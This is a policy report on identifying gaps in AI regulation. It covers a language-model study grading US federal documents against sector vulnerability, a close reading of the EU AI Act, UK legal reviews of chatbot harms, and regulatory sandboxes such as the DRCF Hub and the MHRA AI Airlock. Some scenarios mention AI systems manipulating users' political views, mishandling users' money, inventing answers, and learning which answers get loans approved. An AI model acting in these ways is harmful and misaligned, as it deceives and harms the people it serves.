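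*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions. It ties every score to a provision and records legal force separately, because a voluntary framework may describe a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty. A gap analysis that combined detail and legal force could wrongly treat the US Treasury group's 230 control objectives as binding on banks.

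For the lending model that refuses part-time workers after an unannounced update, the first four steps might produce this under British law:

| | Model wrongly refuses part-time workers | Supplier changes the model without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Discrimination law, if the refusals disadvantage women and the bank can't justify them; the FCA's consumer rules; data protection safeguards for automated decisions | The bank remains responsible for services it buys, but the supplier may owe it notice only if the contract says so |
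| Regulators | Equality and Human Rights Commission, FCA, ICO | FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority for the bank; usually none for the supplier |
| Powers | Each can investigate the bank | Few over the supplier, unless the Treasury has designated it as critical to the financial system |
| Staff | Each regulator must say who could test the model | The same |
| Grade | Partly covered | Mostly uncovered |

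Regulatory coverage is weaker further back in the chain, at the supplier. An analyst who had looked only at the refusals would have found three regulators and probably stopped there.

The fifth step matters because a legal power may never have had any effect in practice. Analysts should ask each regulator when it last used the power in a case involving AI. When 13 British regulators described their approach to AI in 2024, many had issued guidance, but ai@cam found fewer examples of enforcement. Analysts should also date every answer. Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the rules on automated decisions, so a table from 2023 would be wrong about one of the three laws in the lending example.

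When a risk falls outside every regulator's remit, it is harder to name someone to act on it, because nobody is responsible for noticing the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that regulators formally notify the government of any risk that existing rules manage poorly, and that the government be required to consider it and respond, preferably in public. Without a duty to respond, a recorded gap could go unaddressed for years.

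### Counting documents: the MIT project

Reading every relevant rule this closely would take a long time in a country with hundreds of them. MIT's AI Governance Mapping Project uses a language model for a first sort. The project draws on AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. By April 2026, it had classified more than 1,000 documents by the risks and sectors they cover, among other things, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

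Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used this material to ask whether federal policy pays most attention to the sectors that experts consider most vulnerable. They took the 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded how well each document covered 14 sectors and the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy:

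- **Grade 1:** the document doesn't mention the risk or sector.
- **Grade 2:** it mentions the risk or sector in no more than a few sentences, with little or nothing on how to govern it.
- **Grade 3, or "good coverage":** it sets out explicit measures, typically in at least a paragraph for a risk or several sentences for a sector.

Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk or sector. Depth is the share of the documents that mention it that also give it good coverage (grade 3). For example, 93 documents mention finance, so its breadth is 93/684, or 13.6%. Of those 93, 36 give it good coverage, so its depth is 36/93, or 38.7%.

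| Sector or risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57.3% | 68.6% |
| Healthcare and social assistance | 170 | 24.9% | 39.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 13.6% | 38.7% |
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
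| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 11.1% |

No risk had a depth above 50%, so most documents that mention a risk give little detail on what to do about it. Sixteen documents mention the devaluation of human effort, and none gives it good coverage. No document mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems.

### The two divergence scores

Hung and colleagues then compared this coverage with the MIT Delphi study's ratings of each sector's vulnerability on a scale from 1 to 5. They calculated two scores for each risk in each sector.

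The attention divergence uses breadth alone:

- normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) / 4
- sector share = documents mentioning both the risk and the sector / documents mentioning the risk
- attention divergence = normalised vulnerability − sector share

The integrated governance divergence also takes depth into account. Here, depth means the share of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that give good coverage:

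- adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth
- coverage = √(sector share × adjusted depth)
- integrated divergence = normalised vulnerability − coverage

The 0.1 is a floor. Without it, a pair that many documents mentioned but none covered well would get a coverage of zero, as if no document had mentioned it.

Suppose experts rate a sector's vulnerability to some risk as 4, which rescales to (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If 30% of the documents on that risk also mention the sector, the attention divergence is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. If 20% of those documents give good coverage, the adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28. Coverage is then √(0.30 × 0.28), or about 0.29, and the integrated divergence is 0.75 − 0.29 = 0.46.

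The coverage formula can make a sector look better covered when depth is included than when only breadth is counted, even if most documents treat the sector superficially. If the depth in this example were 40%, most of them still would, but coverage would rise to 0.37 and the integrated divergence would fall to 0.38. Comparing sectors on one score is therefore safer than comparing the two scores with each other.

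The researchers combined each sector's 24 divergences into a single figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives extra weight to large divergences. A sector with a divergence of 0.4 for every risk scores 0.4, while one with 0.8 for half the risks and zero for the others scores 0.57, even though the average divergence is 0.4 in both. But squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that gets more attention than its vulnerability suggests can score as badly as one that gets less.

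Finance had the largest attention divergence of any sector. The median expert rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but the sector appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad category of risk. For fraud, the rating was 5 and the sector share was 20%, which gives an attention divergence of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

Healthcare joined finance at the top when the ranking took depth into account. Its exact position is less certain, because it swapped places with national security when the researchers lowered the floor from 0.1 to 0.05.

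For multi-agent risks, the raw count is more useful than the formula. Only nine documents mention them, so adding or removing one could change a sector's share by about 11 percentage points. But nine out of 684 is very few for a risk to which the experts judged several sectors highly vulnerable. Policymakers may also be slow to respond, since some of the enacted documents took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days.

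### Why a high score doesn't prove a gap

A high score shows only that federal documents about AI mention a sector less often, or in less detail, than its vulnerability rating would suggest. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and present the scores as a way to choose where to look further.

The biggest omission is general law, because AGORA mostly leaves out laws that affect AI without addressing it directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for example, bans discrimination in American lending and entitles rejected applicants to reasons, whether a person or a model turned them down. Finance has many such laws, so its high score may partly reflect how much regulation it already had. These laws may still leave a gap, since a lender may be unable to give accurate reasons for a complex model's decision, but an analyst would have to read the law to find out.

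The count also gives a bill that Congress never passed the same weight as a statute in force, and a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive order. A sector could therefore look well covered without having a single binding rule. Even detailed, binding text doesn't show whether anyone enforces it.

The arithmetic also makes large divergences almost inevitable. When experts rate a sector's vulnerability as 5, the attention divergence falls to zero only if every document on that risk mentions the sector. But not every federal document on fraud should discuss banks, since some concern benefits or elections. The experts also rated sectors in general rather than in the United States, so their ratings don't reflect how well American law already protects each one.

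The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes the results as indicative and says a systematic validation study is still under way. An appendix to the paper by Hung and colleagues also swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. This may be a layout error, but anyone relying on the 20% figure for fraud should first check the underlying data.

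### Close reading: the EU AI Act

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, read the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems almost word by word to find out which AI risks those requirements address. Close reading can show what a rule requires, which counting documents can't.

They first split Articles 8 to 15 into single requirements, mainly by looking for words such as "shall". For example, a paragraph saying that companies shall test a system and that the tests shall ensure certain things became two requirements. This gave 111 candidates. They then removed 24 that placed no duty of their own on companies, such as permissions and tasks for the European Commission, leaving 87.

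Four AI engineers and researchers then sorted the 87 requirements independently, and the team combined their answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judgements. Only 27 requirements (31%) dealt directly with a source of risk specific to AI. Another 40 required companies to set up or run a process, and 20 required documents. Two researchers used the raters' notes to compile a list of 40 risk sources, including unrepresentative training data, data poisoning and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily).

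The list omits some risks that engineers worry about, such as distribution shift, where conditions change after training. For example, a bank might train a lending model in good years and then use it in a recession. Article 9 requires companies to identify the known and foreseeable risks of their systems, and an economic downturn is surely foreseeable, so someone who compares only the list with a risk map might mistakenly report this as a gap.

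This catch-all makes grading difficult. Analysts who ignore Article 9 will report gaps that the law already covers in general terms, while those who treat it as full coverage will find hardly any gaps, because almost any risk is foreseeable to someone. "Partly covered" is the most sensible grade, since protection depends on the company recognising the risk and on a regulator being able to tell when it hasn't.

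Close reading has its own weaknesses. The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least, at 0.61, on which requirements concerned AI risks, the study's main question. All four had similar backgrounds and worked for the same institution, so a group of lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently.

The study also describes the Act as first published. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Regulation 2026/1744 later changed the schedule for several high-risk obligations. Even a well-drafted rule leaves a risk uncovered until the rule applies.

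The two methods work best in sequence, because four people can classify 87 requirements carefully but could hardly do the same for 684 documents. Counting documents can first suggest which risks and sectors look neglected. Lawyers can then read the rules that apply to those, including the general laws that the count left out.

### Legal reviews of gaps in UK law

British reviewers have mostly started from people who might suffer harm and asked which laws would help them. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO, which also practises as a law firm, examined four imagined cases involving AI assistants. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes them:

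- a wellbeing assistant that doesn't notice a user's mental health getting worse
- a personal assistant that spends and invests a user's money badly
- a legal assistant that gives wrong advice about housing or benefits claims
- a companion that gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant

The lawyers found significant gaps in all four cases, for different reasons. The wellbeing assistant may not be covered by the rules on medical devices, which apply only to products with a medical purpose. A company can therefore avoid the strictest rules by advertising "emotional support", even if people use the product as they would use one sold as therapy. The law also offers no clear remedy if the political companion influences someone's opinions.

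In the legal advice case, a rule exists but its requirements are unclear. A user who sues may have to prove that the developer fell short of a reasonable standard of care, and it isn't clear whether failing to prevent invented legal information would count. Evidence is also hard to get, because data protection law entitles people to general information about how a company uses their data, but not to an account of how the assistant behaved in their case. Smakman notes that users who trust an assistant may not notice the error.

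Research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, supports the finding on legal advice. New Law Journal's *Regulator finds gaps in AI safeguards* reports that almost all the standards found to apply to AI legal tools for consumers were designed for other purposes, or were voluntary with no means of enforcement.

An earlier review by AWO considered three scenarios in which automated decisions harm groups of people without anyone processing their personal data. In one, the Metropolitan Police uses an algorithm to decide where to send patrols. If too many patrols go to one neighbourhood, residents may face more stops and searches even though the system holds no information about them as individuals. Their data protection rights would be of little use, because there would be no personal data to ask about or correct.

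These reviews explain why protection fails much better than document counts do. But the lawyers chose scenarios in which people were vulnerable or the harm could be widespread, so the results can't show how often the law fails in ordinary cases. The reviews also date quickly. The 2025 review came out before the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which contains AI provisions. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* also describes a planned Police Reform Bill that would create a legal framework and an independent regulator for police facial recognition.

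### New law or better use of old law

People who read the same British law disagree about what to do next. Ashurst's *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI* reports that the DRCF's members had argued that existing law covers AI agents in a paper on the future of such agents, before their joint statement of October 2026. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law, published a draft statement on who is liable when AI causes harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the taskforce tried to reassure readers that the law is less uncertain than they may think. The taskforce has some interest in that conclusion, and its statement doesn't bind the courts.

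The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, was more worried in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). It described possible cases where an autonomous system causes harm and "no natural or legal person is liable", according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

The two positions are closer than they seem. The taskforce starts from the fact that an AI system isn't a legal person, so nobody can hold it liable, as Pinsent Masons explains. A victim has to find a person or company to sue and, in a negligence case, must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. If the developer, the bank and the bank's staff all took reasonable care and an AI agent still emptied a customer's account, the law of negligence would apply, but the customer might get nothing from it. Whether that is a gap depends on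 who ought to bear the loss, which is as much a political question as a legal one.

The regulators say existing law applies, but it is also unclear whether anyone will enforce it. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* observes that the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom have published guidance on AI but avoided enforcement. New legislation would only give an understaffed regulator more to enforce. Regulators could instead bring a few well-chosen cases, without waiting for Parliament, to show companies what the law requires.

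However, better enforcement can't fill a gap where no rule exists or no regulator has the remit to act. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) report that after a series of tragedies involving companion chatbots, Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules for them. California's law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue if a breach injures them. A similar law in Britain would probably cover the wellbeing assistant without anyone having to decide whether it was a medical device.

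The hardest cases are those where a rule exists but nobody knows how it applies to AI, such as the standard of care for an AI legal assistant. Parliament could define the standard, but it might choose badly before anyone has much experience of these products. The courts could develop it case by case, but only after someone has been harmed and can afford a lawyer. Regulators can sometimes settle the question by applying the rules to a real product before it goes on sale.

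## Finding gaps through joint advice services and sandboxes

A real product raises questions that people can miss when they compare rules with a list of risks. Suppose a start-up wants to estimate people's ages from a short video so a website can keep children out. Someone reading the law would see that online safety rules deal with children's access and data protection rules limit what the company may collect, and might record both risks as covered. But the start-up has to decide how long to keep the video, what to do about a 19-year-old who looks 16, and whether the records needed to satisfy Ofcom are more than the ICO would allow. The two regulators may give conflicting answers, or neither may have an answer.

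These questions can come up in a joint advice service, where several regulators tell a company how existing rules apply to its product, or in a sandbox. In some sandboxes, the government can also relax a rule during the test.

### The DRCF's AI and Digital Hub

From April 2024 to March 2025, the DRCF's four members ran a pilot called the AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies free, informal and non-binding advice. According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), an applicant's product had to meet four criteria:

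- it used AI or other digital technology
- it was new, or adapted something in a new way
- it could benefit consumers, businesses or the British economy
- it fell under at least two of the DRCF's regulators

The last criterion made the Hub good at finding overlaps, because simpler questions went back to a single regulator. It also excluded some awkward cases. For example, it would have ruled out a health app that concerned only the ICO and the medicines regulator, which isn't a DRCF member.

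A successful application went through six steps:

1. The company described its product and the regulatory problem it faced.
2. Staff checked the application against the criteria and worked with the company to sharpen its question.
3. One regulator took the lead and drafted an answer with policy and legal specialists from the others.
4. The regulators settled their differences, including how much risk each was willing to take in giving advice. A board with a director from each regulator met every fortnight to deal with wider problems.
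5. Every regulator involved signed off the answer.
6. The DRCF turned some of the answers into anonymised case studies for other companies.

Sharpening the question was essential because some applicants didn't know the rules well enough to ask about them. *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (Jones, 2025) reports that one applicant told the DRCF the advice had extended its questions into "areas I didn't know I needed to ask about". A company like this can't find its gaps by searching a library of guidance. One of the eight published case studies concerns a start-up that checks users' ages and needed to know what it had to do under both online safety and data protection law. Another concerns a company that makes digital services accessible and wanted to know how far it had to explain its AI tools.

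The Hub received 30 applications. Nine companies got a full response and 11 got partial help, while the rest didn't meet the criteria, gave too little information or stopped responding. Most applicants were small or very small businesses, and most asked about AI. A marketing campaign produced 3.1 million impressions on LinkedIn, or about 100,000 per application, so a lack of awareness was probably not the only thing that kept companies from applying.

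The target for answers was eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, with the slowest taking about three times as long as planned. A start-up with six months of money left might have to launch before it heard back.

The DRCF attributes the delays partly to scheduling, unclear questions and the regulators' different sign-off procedures. It also says regulators were still developing some of the relevant guidance. A delay for that reason is useful evidence, since it means a company has asked about a rule the regulator hasn't finished interpreting.

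Each accepted applicant received an answer on every issue where the regulators could take a position. The issues where they couldn't would be the most useful evidence for a gap analysis, but the DRCF's paper on the pilot doesn't list them. The DRCF could publish such a list without naming any company. The paper also says that fully cohesive answers were still an aim, which suggests that companies sometimes received separate views from several regulators.

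### What the Hub's evaluator found

The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES) to evaluate the pilot independently. CSES used interviews, documents and feedback from those involved. Companies told CSES that they understood the requirements better, made decisions with more confidence and saved time and money. One company made Britain a priority market after receiving advice and put more resources into expanding there.

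CSES also found that the regulators had become quicker at giving informal advice and trusted one another more after working on the same cases. It praised how they governed the project. But it found that some companies had expected faster answers than the Hub could give, and that the DRCF should have realised sooner that it needed to keep promoting the service.

These findings make it plausible that the advice helped, but they rest mainly on what participants said about a free service they had chosen to use. Nobody compared the 20 companies with similar ones that got no advice. The DRCF also doesn't say in its summary whether any regulator changed a rule or guidance because of a case, which would be the clearest sign that the Hub had closed a gap.

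CSES recommended continuing the Hub on a modestly larger scale, with a simpler application process, separate routes for simple and complex questions, and more flexible deadlines. It expected the Hub to offer the best value if it combined individual advice with other services, such as regulatory sprints (short periods of joint work on one subject).

### What each answer cost

The DRCF published the pilot's costs, which few programmes of this kind do. The largest item is "resourcing", which presumably means staff.

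| Cost | Total | Per organisation helped (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, November 2023 to March 2024 | £256,009 | £12,800 |
| Delivery: resourcing | £803,498 | £40,200 |
| Delivery: marketing, video, evaluation, website, travel and events | £209,741 | £10,500 |
| **Total** | **£1,269,248** | **£63,500** |

Delivery alone cost £1,013,239, or about £50,700 per organisation. The total cost was about £63,500 per organisation, but this average counts partial and full answers equally. Dividing the total by the nine full responses gives about £141,000 each, which overstates the cost of a response because the 11 other companies also got some help and staff also wrote case studies.

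A mature service should cost less per company. The initial design would already be paid for, and staff could reuse the application form, the terms and conditions and much of the website, and draw on earlier answers. Most importantly, some costs stay the same however many companies apply. If half of the delivery cost were fixed and the other half rose in line with the number of cases, a service that helped 40 companies a year would cost about £1.52 million, or £38,000 per company. The DRCF hasn't published the actual split, so this only illustrates the effect of volume.

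The benefits are harder to quantify. Companies reported savings, but the DRCF's paper doesn't give amounts. It also puts no value on what other companies learned from the case studies, what regulators learned about new products, or any harm that customers avoided because a company corrected a fault before launch. One applicant said that without the Hub it would have entered the British market without knowing what rules existed. Preventing one serious breach of data protection law might justify a large part of the budget, but the evidence doesn't show whether the Hub prevented any.

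### From single cases to themes

In October 2025, the DRCF replaced the pilot with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which focuses on one subject at a time, starting with AI agents. Over the next six months, the hub asked for written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, in London and Edinburgh, according to the DRCF (2026). Participants included Salesforce and the travel search company Skyscanner, which are much larger than most of the pilot's applicants.

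The companies raised several problems that involve more than one regulator. An agent can keep working long after its user has forgotten the original instruction, so it may become unclear what the user has agreed to. Participants discussed giving instructions an expiry point. For example, an agent looking for a mortgage would stop once its user had one. They also said responsibility is hard to trace when one company's agent works inside another company's software, and asked the regulators for common standards covering a customer's whole transaction.

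Working by theme is probably cheaper than answering companies individually, and reaches more of them. But a roundtable mostly collects opinions about where the gaps are, while an individual case forces regulators to decide what one company may do. The DRCF had said it would keep offering informal advice under the new model, yet its account of the first series describes no individual cases. Its 2026/27 workplan includes a review of regulatory measures for managing AI risks, which would be a good place to test the companies' complaints against particular products.

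### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox, the AI Airlock, mainly to find problems in its own rules. The sandbox tests AI that counts as a medical device, and it doesn't appear to relax any rules for the companies taking part. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how the pilot worked in the year to March 2025.

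About 40 organisations applied during a two-week window. Two reviewers assessed each application, the team interviewed nine candidates, and it chose five. One of those became insolvent, which left four. Each project then had four stages:

1. **Orientation:** the MHRA and the company studied the product and the rules that applied to it.
2. **Planning:** they reviewed possible gaps and designed a test for one regulatory problem.
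3. **Testing:** they used expert workshops, tests on a computer or trials in hospitals, where doctors saw how the AI behaved but didn't base decisions about patients on it. Meanwhile, the team analysed the rules in more depth.
4. **Review:** they combined the results into recommendations.

For each project, the team identified 30 to 40 relevant documents and read five to ten closely. The MHRA admits this may have missed something. It also used "gap" for anything that could be improved, including unclear wording, so the gaps it reports are often less serious than a risk that no regulator can act on.

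| Product | What the team tested | Gap or overlap found |
|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips), which summarises radiology reports | 4,000 artificial reports written by a language model, with another model as judge | No rule says whether or when artificial data can count as evidence that a device complies |
| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica), which answers clinical questions | Whether looking up official guidelines reduces invented answers | Risk standards don't say how to handle invented or inconsistent answers |
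| OncoFlow, which supports cancer teams | Ways of explaining the model's output to different people | No clear standard for what clinicians, patients and regulators each need to know |
| FAMOS (Newton's Tree), which monitors AI in hospitals | Live monitoring at two hospital sites | Rules focus on reacting to incidents, and it is unclear who must act on early warnings |

FAMOS is the best example of why it helps to watch a product in use. The team reviewed 180 reports and found that staff at one hospital were relying too much on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed. Someone reading the rules could have guessed that staff might rely on the AI too much, but not that a monitoring system could detect this early while nobody was clearly responsible for responding. Participants in a workshop also warned that reporting every disagreement between a doctor and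 an AI system could make serious cases hard to spot.

In the SmartGuideline test, the product made nothing up when answering 436 medical questions, while a model without access to the guidelines made something up 23 times, or about 5% of the time. This is good evidence that looking up the guidelines helps, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. A product that made things up in 0.7% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test without a mistake. If it answered 10,000 questions a day, about 70 of those answers would contain something made up. The MHRA therefore recommends encouraging the technique and making sure people report errors after launch.

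The same project exposed an overlap between the rules for medical devices and the law on health records. A manufacturer could treat occasional invented answers as part of the performance it claims for its device. But once an answer enters a patient's record, the law requires that record to be accurate, so a device that meets its specification might still put a hospital in breach of health records law.

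The Philips test was weaker, since its data came from a hospital dataset that was also in the language model's training data, which makes good results less informative. Using one model to judge another could also repeat the same errors instead of catching them. The MHRA didn't inspect any company's technical file or test data, on the grounds that it was looking for regulatory problems, not approving products. That is reasonable for that purpose, but the results shouldn't be used as proof that a product is safe.

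The University of Nottingham evaluated the pilot through observation, documents and 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Participants found the pilot open and collaborative, and one company liked that the regulator would "venture into the grey" instead of paraphrasing the law. Participants also thought the testing period was too short and wanted other regulators more closely involved. Above all, they wanted the pilot to produce practical public guidance.

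### The Airlock's second phase

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, chosen from 51 applications, in the year to March 2026. This time the MHRA picked three regulatory problems and looked for several products that raised each one, which made it easier to tell general gaps from problems peculiar to one product.

One problem was determining when software becomes a medical device. Pilot applicants had mentioned this uncertainty most often, but the team had left it out for lack of time. In the second phase, the team examined TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes notes. Writing down what a doctor says is clerical work, but suggesting a diagnostic code may influence treatment. Numan's weight-loss assistant raised a similar question about when wellness support becomes medical use.

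The MHRA found that products built on language models can drift across this line without being redesigned, unless their makers actively restrict what the products do. Classifying a product by its stated purpose at launch is therefore not enough to catch the change. The sandbox also exposed a gap that the MHRA has no power to close, because products that never count as medical devices are outside its remit even if hospitals use them.

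Another problem was how to regulate updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer and its assessor agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will check them. This could avoid a full reassessment each time a model improves. The MHRA found that manufacturers need clearer guidance on what such a plan may cover, and that the thresholds should depend on whether a change matters to patients. With enough scans, a statistical test can detect a fall in accuracy too small to affect anyone's care, but it may miss a dangerous fall in accuracy for a rare disease.

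MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* says the companies carried out all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves, although the MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods. This is an important limitation of the evidence because a company has little reason to look hard for a fault that would delay its product. The MHRA could pay a university or hospital to repeat the tests behind the most important findings.

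Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase and found that participants were very satisfied. Their most consistent request was again for clearer guidance. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, in which the MHRA plans to tie each output to a specific MHRA action. That should make it possible to check how many gaps the phase closes, which is more informative than surveying participants' satisfaction again.

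### The planned AI Growth Lab

The government wants a sandbox that can test AI products against the rules, make targeted changes to those rules for participants, and monitor the results. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (October 2025) asked for evidence on such a sandbox, which would cover the whole economy and be for AI products "that current regulation hinders". The law firm Wiggin reports that the government considered running one central lab itself or letting regulators run several, with a lead regulator for each.

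The lab doesn't exist yet. In June 2026, a minister told the UK Parliament (2026) that the government planned to legislate for it and would give details shortly. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published the next month, said the lab would bring several regulators together and the sandbox powers would come from a Regulating for Growth Bill. The government kept the plan after the change of prime minister, and in September HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) said the powers would be ready to use in 2027.

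Under the July guidance, the process starts when someone identifies a law that blocks innovation or growth. The government then legislates for a sandbox, and companies apply to join. Each company agrees the scope and safeguards before testing its product on the live market. If the evidence shows that the legal change is safe and effective, ministers can ask Parliament to make it permanent.

This procedure is designed to find rules that are too strict. It could also work well for overlaps, such as two regulators demanding the same test in different formats. But weak legal protection for its customers gives a company no reason to apply, and the published steps don't include tightening a rule if a test reveals a harm that the rules don't cover.

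### Objections and replies

Advice services and sandboxes see few companies, and those companies chose to come. The Hub helped 20 organisations and the Airlock has completed tests on 11 products. The Airlock also selected applicants partly for their readiness and commitment, so a careless manufacturer would probably not have applied or got in.

Relying on volunteers makes it harder to measure gaps than to find them. One product can reveal that nobody has to act on a warning from a hospital's monitoring system, but 11 products can't show how many hospitals are affected. Companies that volunteer may also never reveal the gaps that others exploit. Regulators can partly correct for this by choosing subjects from the shared risk map and by checking incidents and complaints about companies that didn't take part.

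Participants may also get an unfair advantage. Jones approvingly quotes a Hub applicant who said the advice gave it almost "a competitive edge", and companies in the Airlock pilot said it raised their public profile. The usual remedy is to publish what everyone learned. The Hub published eight case studies, but competitors would gain more if it published the lesson of every case soon after the company gets its answer. A regulator that has spent months helping a company may also find it harder to criticise the product later, so staff who advised the company should stay out of any later decision to approve or investigate its product.

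The advantage would be greater in the AI Growth Lab, because participants could sell something the law stops their competitors from selling. Making a successful change permanent would end this advantage, but Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, doubts that the government can do so quickly. Carr also expects the bill to make regulation more complex, and businesses already find complexity costly.

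The most serious objection is that sandboxes create pressure to weaken protections. In the United States, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that a proposed federal sandbox law would allow broad deregulation in the name of innovation. In Britain, Eleonor Duhs of the law firm Bates Wells objected to the idea of "switching off" laws that Parliament has passed and warned of constitutional problems, according to IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI growth labs proposal*.

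The British government's main answer is a set of red lines that no sandbox could cross. Wiggin says the government intends them to cover consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. In March 2026, Earl Russell asked in the House of Lords whether safety obligations would be among them, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, said the lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The July guidance adds time limits and the ability to stop a test. These protections are sensible, but their strength depends on the wording of the law, since "safety" could mean every safety rule or only the general principle that products should be safe.

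The objection applies much less to the Hub and the Airlock. Neither suspended the law, and the Airlock's recommendations are mostly for more guidance and better monitoring. The benefits of loosening rules may also be smaller than ministers hope. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* welcomes the lab but says the biggest barriers to adopting AI are missing skills, data that isn't ready to use, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do.

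Regulators can also use a sandbox to find missing rules. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) reports that Utah's Office of AI Policy lets companies test products under customised oversight while it studies where more regulation might be necessary. Britain could use the Growth Lab in the same way by requiring every evaluation to report any harm that existing rules failed to cover, and by requiring ministers to respond to any such report as they would to a request to remove a rule.

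## Scanning for emerging AI risks

A sandbox can only test products that already exist. Horizon scanners look for earlier signs of risk, such as a research result, a new kind of fraud or an odd pattern in loan applications. Health services have scanned for new drugs and devices for more than 20 years, and conservation scientists ran their first yearly scan in 2009. Researchers have since compared some of these scans with what happened, so regulators have a rough idea of how often a scan for AI risks will be wrong.

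### From an early sign to a decision

Suppose the banks and regulators that mapped lending risks now want to know what to expect next. They could scan in seven steps:

1. They set a question and a time frame: which new uses of AI could harm borrowers or lenders by the end of 2028?
2. They gather signals from research papers, start-ups' advertising, complaints, fraud teams and regulators abroad.
3. They filter out signals that the risk map already covers, that have nothing to do with lending, or that couldn't plausibly lead to harm by 2028.
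4. They group the rest. A fraud team has seen 30 nearly identical applications arrive within a minute, a start-up is advertising an AI agent that hunts for loans, and a paper has shown that agents can learn which answers get an application approved. All of this suggests that borrowers may soon send agents to apply for them.
5. They judge how likely this is by 2028 and how much harm it could do.
6. They decide who acts, and when. The FCA might agree to review its guidance once agents submit 5% of the applications at any bank.
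7. At the end of 2028, they check what happened, including anything they missed.

The end date may look like a formality, but without one nobody can ever say that the scan was wrong.

Gathering signals is harder for AI than for medicines. *Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 49 papers on scanning for medical technology, because the methods for medicines don't carry over to devices, which go through different development and approval processes. A new drug goes through years of clinical trials, which horizon scanners can follow. Most AI products need no licence, and a company can add a risky feature in an overnight update.

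Companies know what they are planning but often misjudge when it will happen. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* compares the licensing dates that companies gave a British horizon-scanning centre for 123 drugs with the actual dates. Only 44% of the predicted application dates and 24% of the predicted approval dates were right to within a month, although the drugs were already in late-stage development. A start-up's claim that its AI loan agent will launch next spring deserves at least as much doubt.

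Companies' reasons for keeping quiet about faults also apply to horizon scanning. The DRCF told people who answered its 2025 call for views that their responses would go to all four member regulators and might be subject to freedom of information rules. It was right to warn them, but the warning can't have encouraged them to be frank.

Scanners should keep a list of the signals they reject. If AI loan agents cause heavy losses in 2028, scanners can check the list to see whether they missed the signs and need better sources, or rejected them and need a better filter. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, a paper on horizon scanning in health, notes that there is no standard guidance for reporting how scanners find, select and rank new technologies. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell what a published scan left out.

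### Choosing a method

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | People from different fields can connect signals within a day | Senior or talkative people can dominate | Grouping signals |
| Delphi study | Experts judge independently and give reasons | It takes months, and experts can agree and still be wrong | Judging likelihood and consequence |
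| Scenarios | Planners can test a decision against several futures | Readers may take them for predictions | Deciding who acts |
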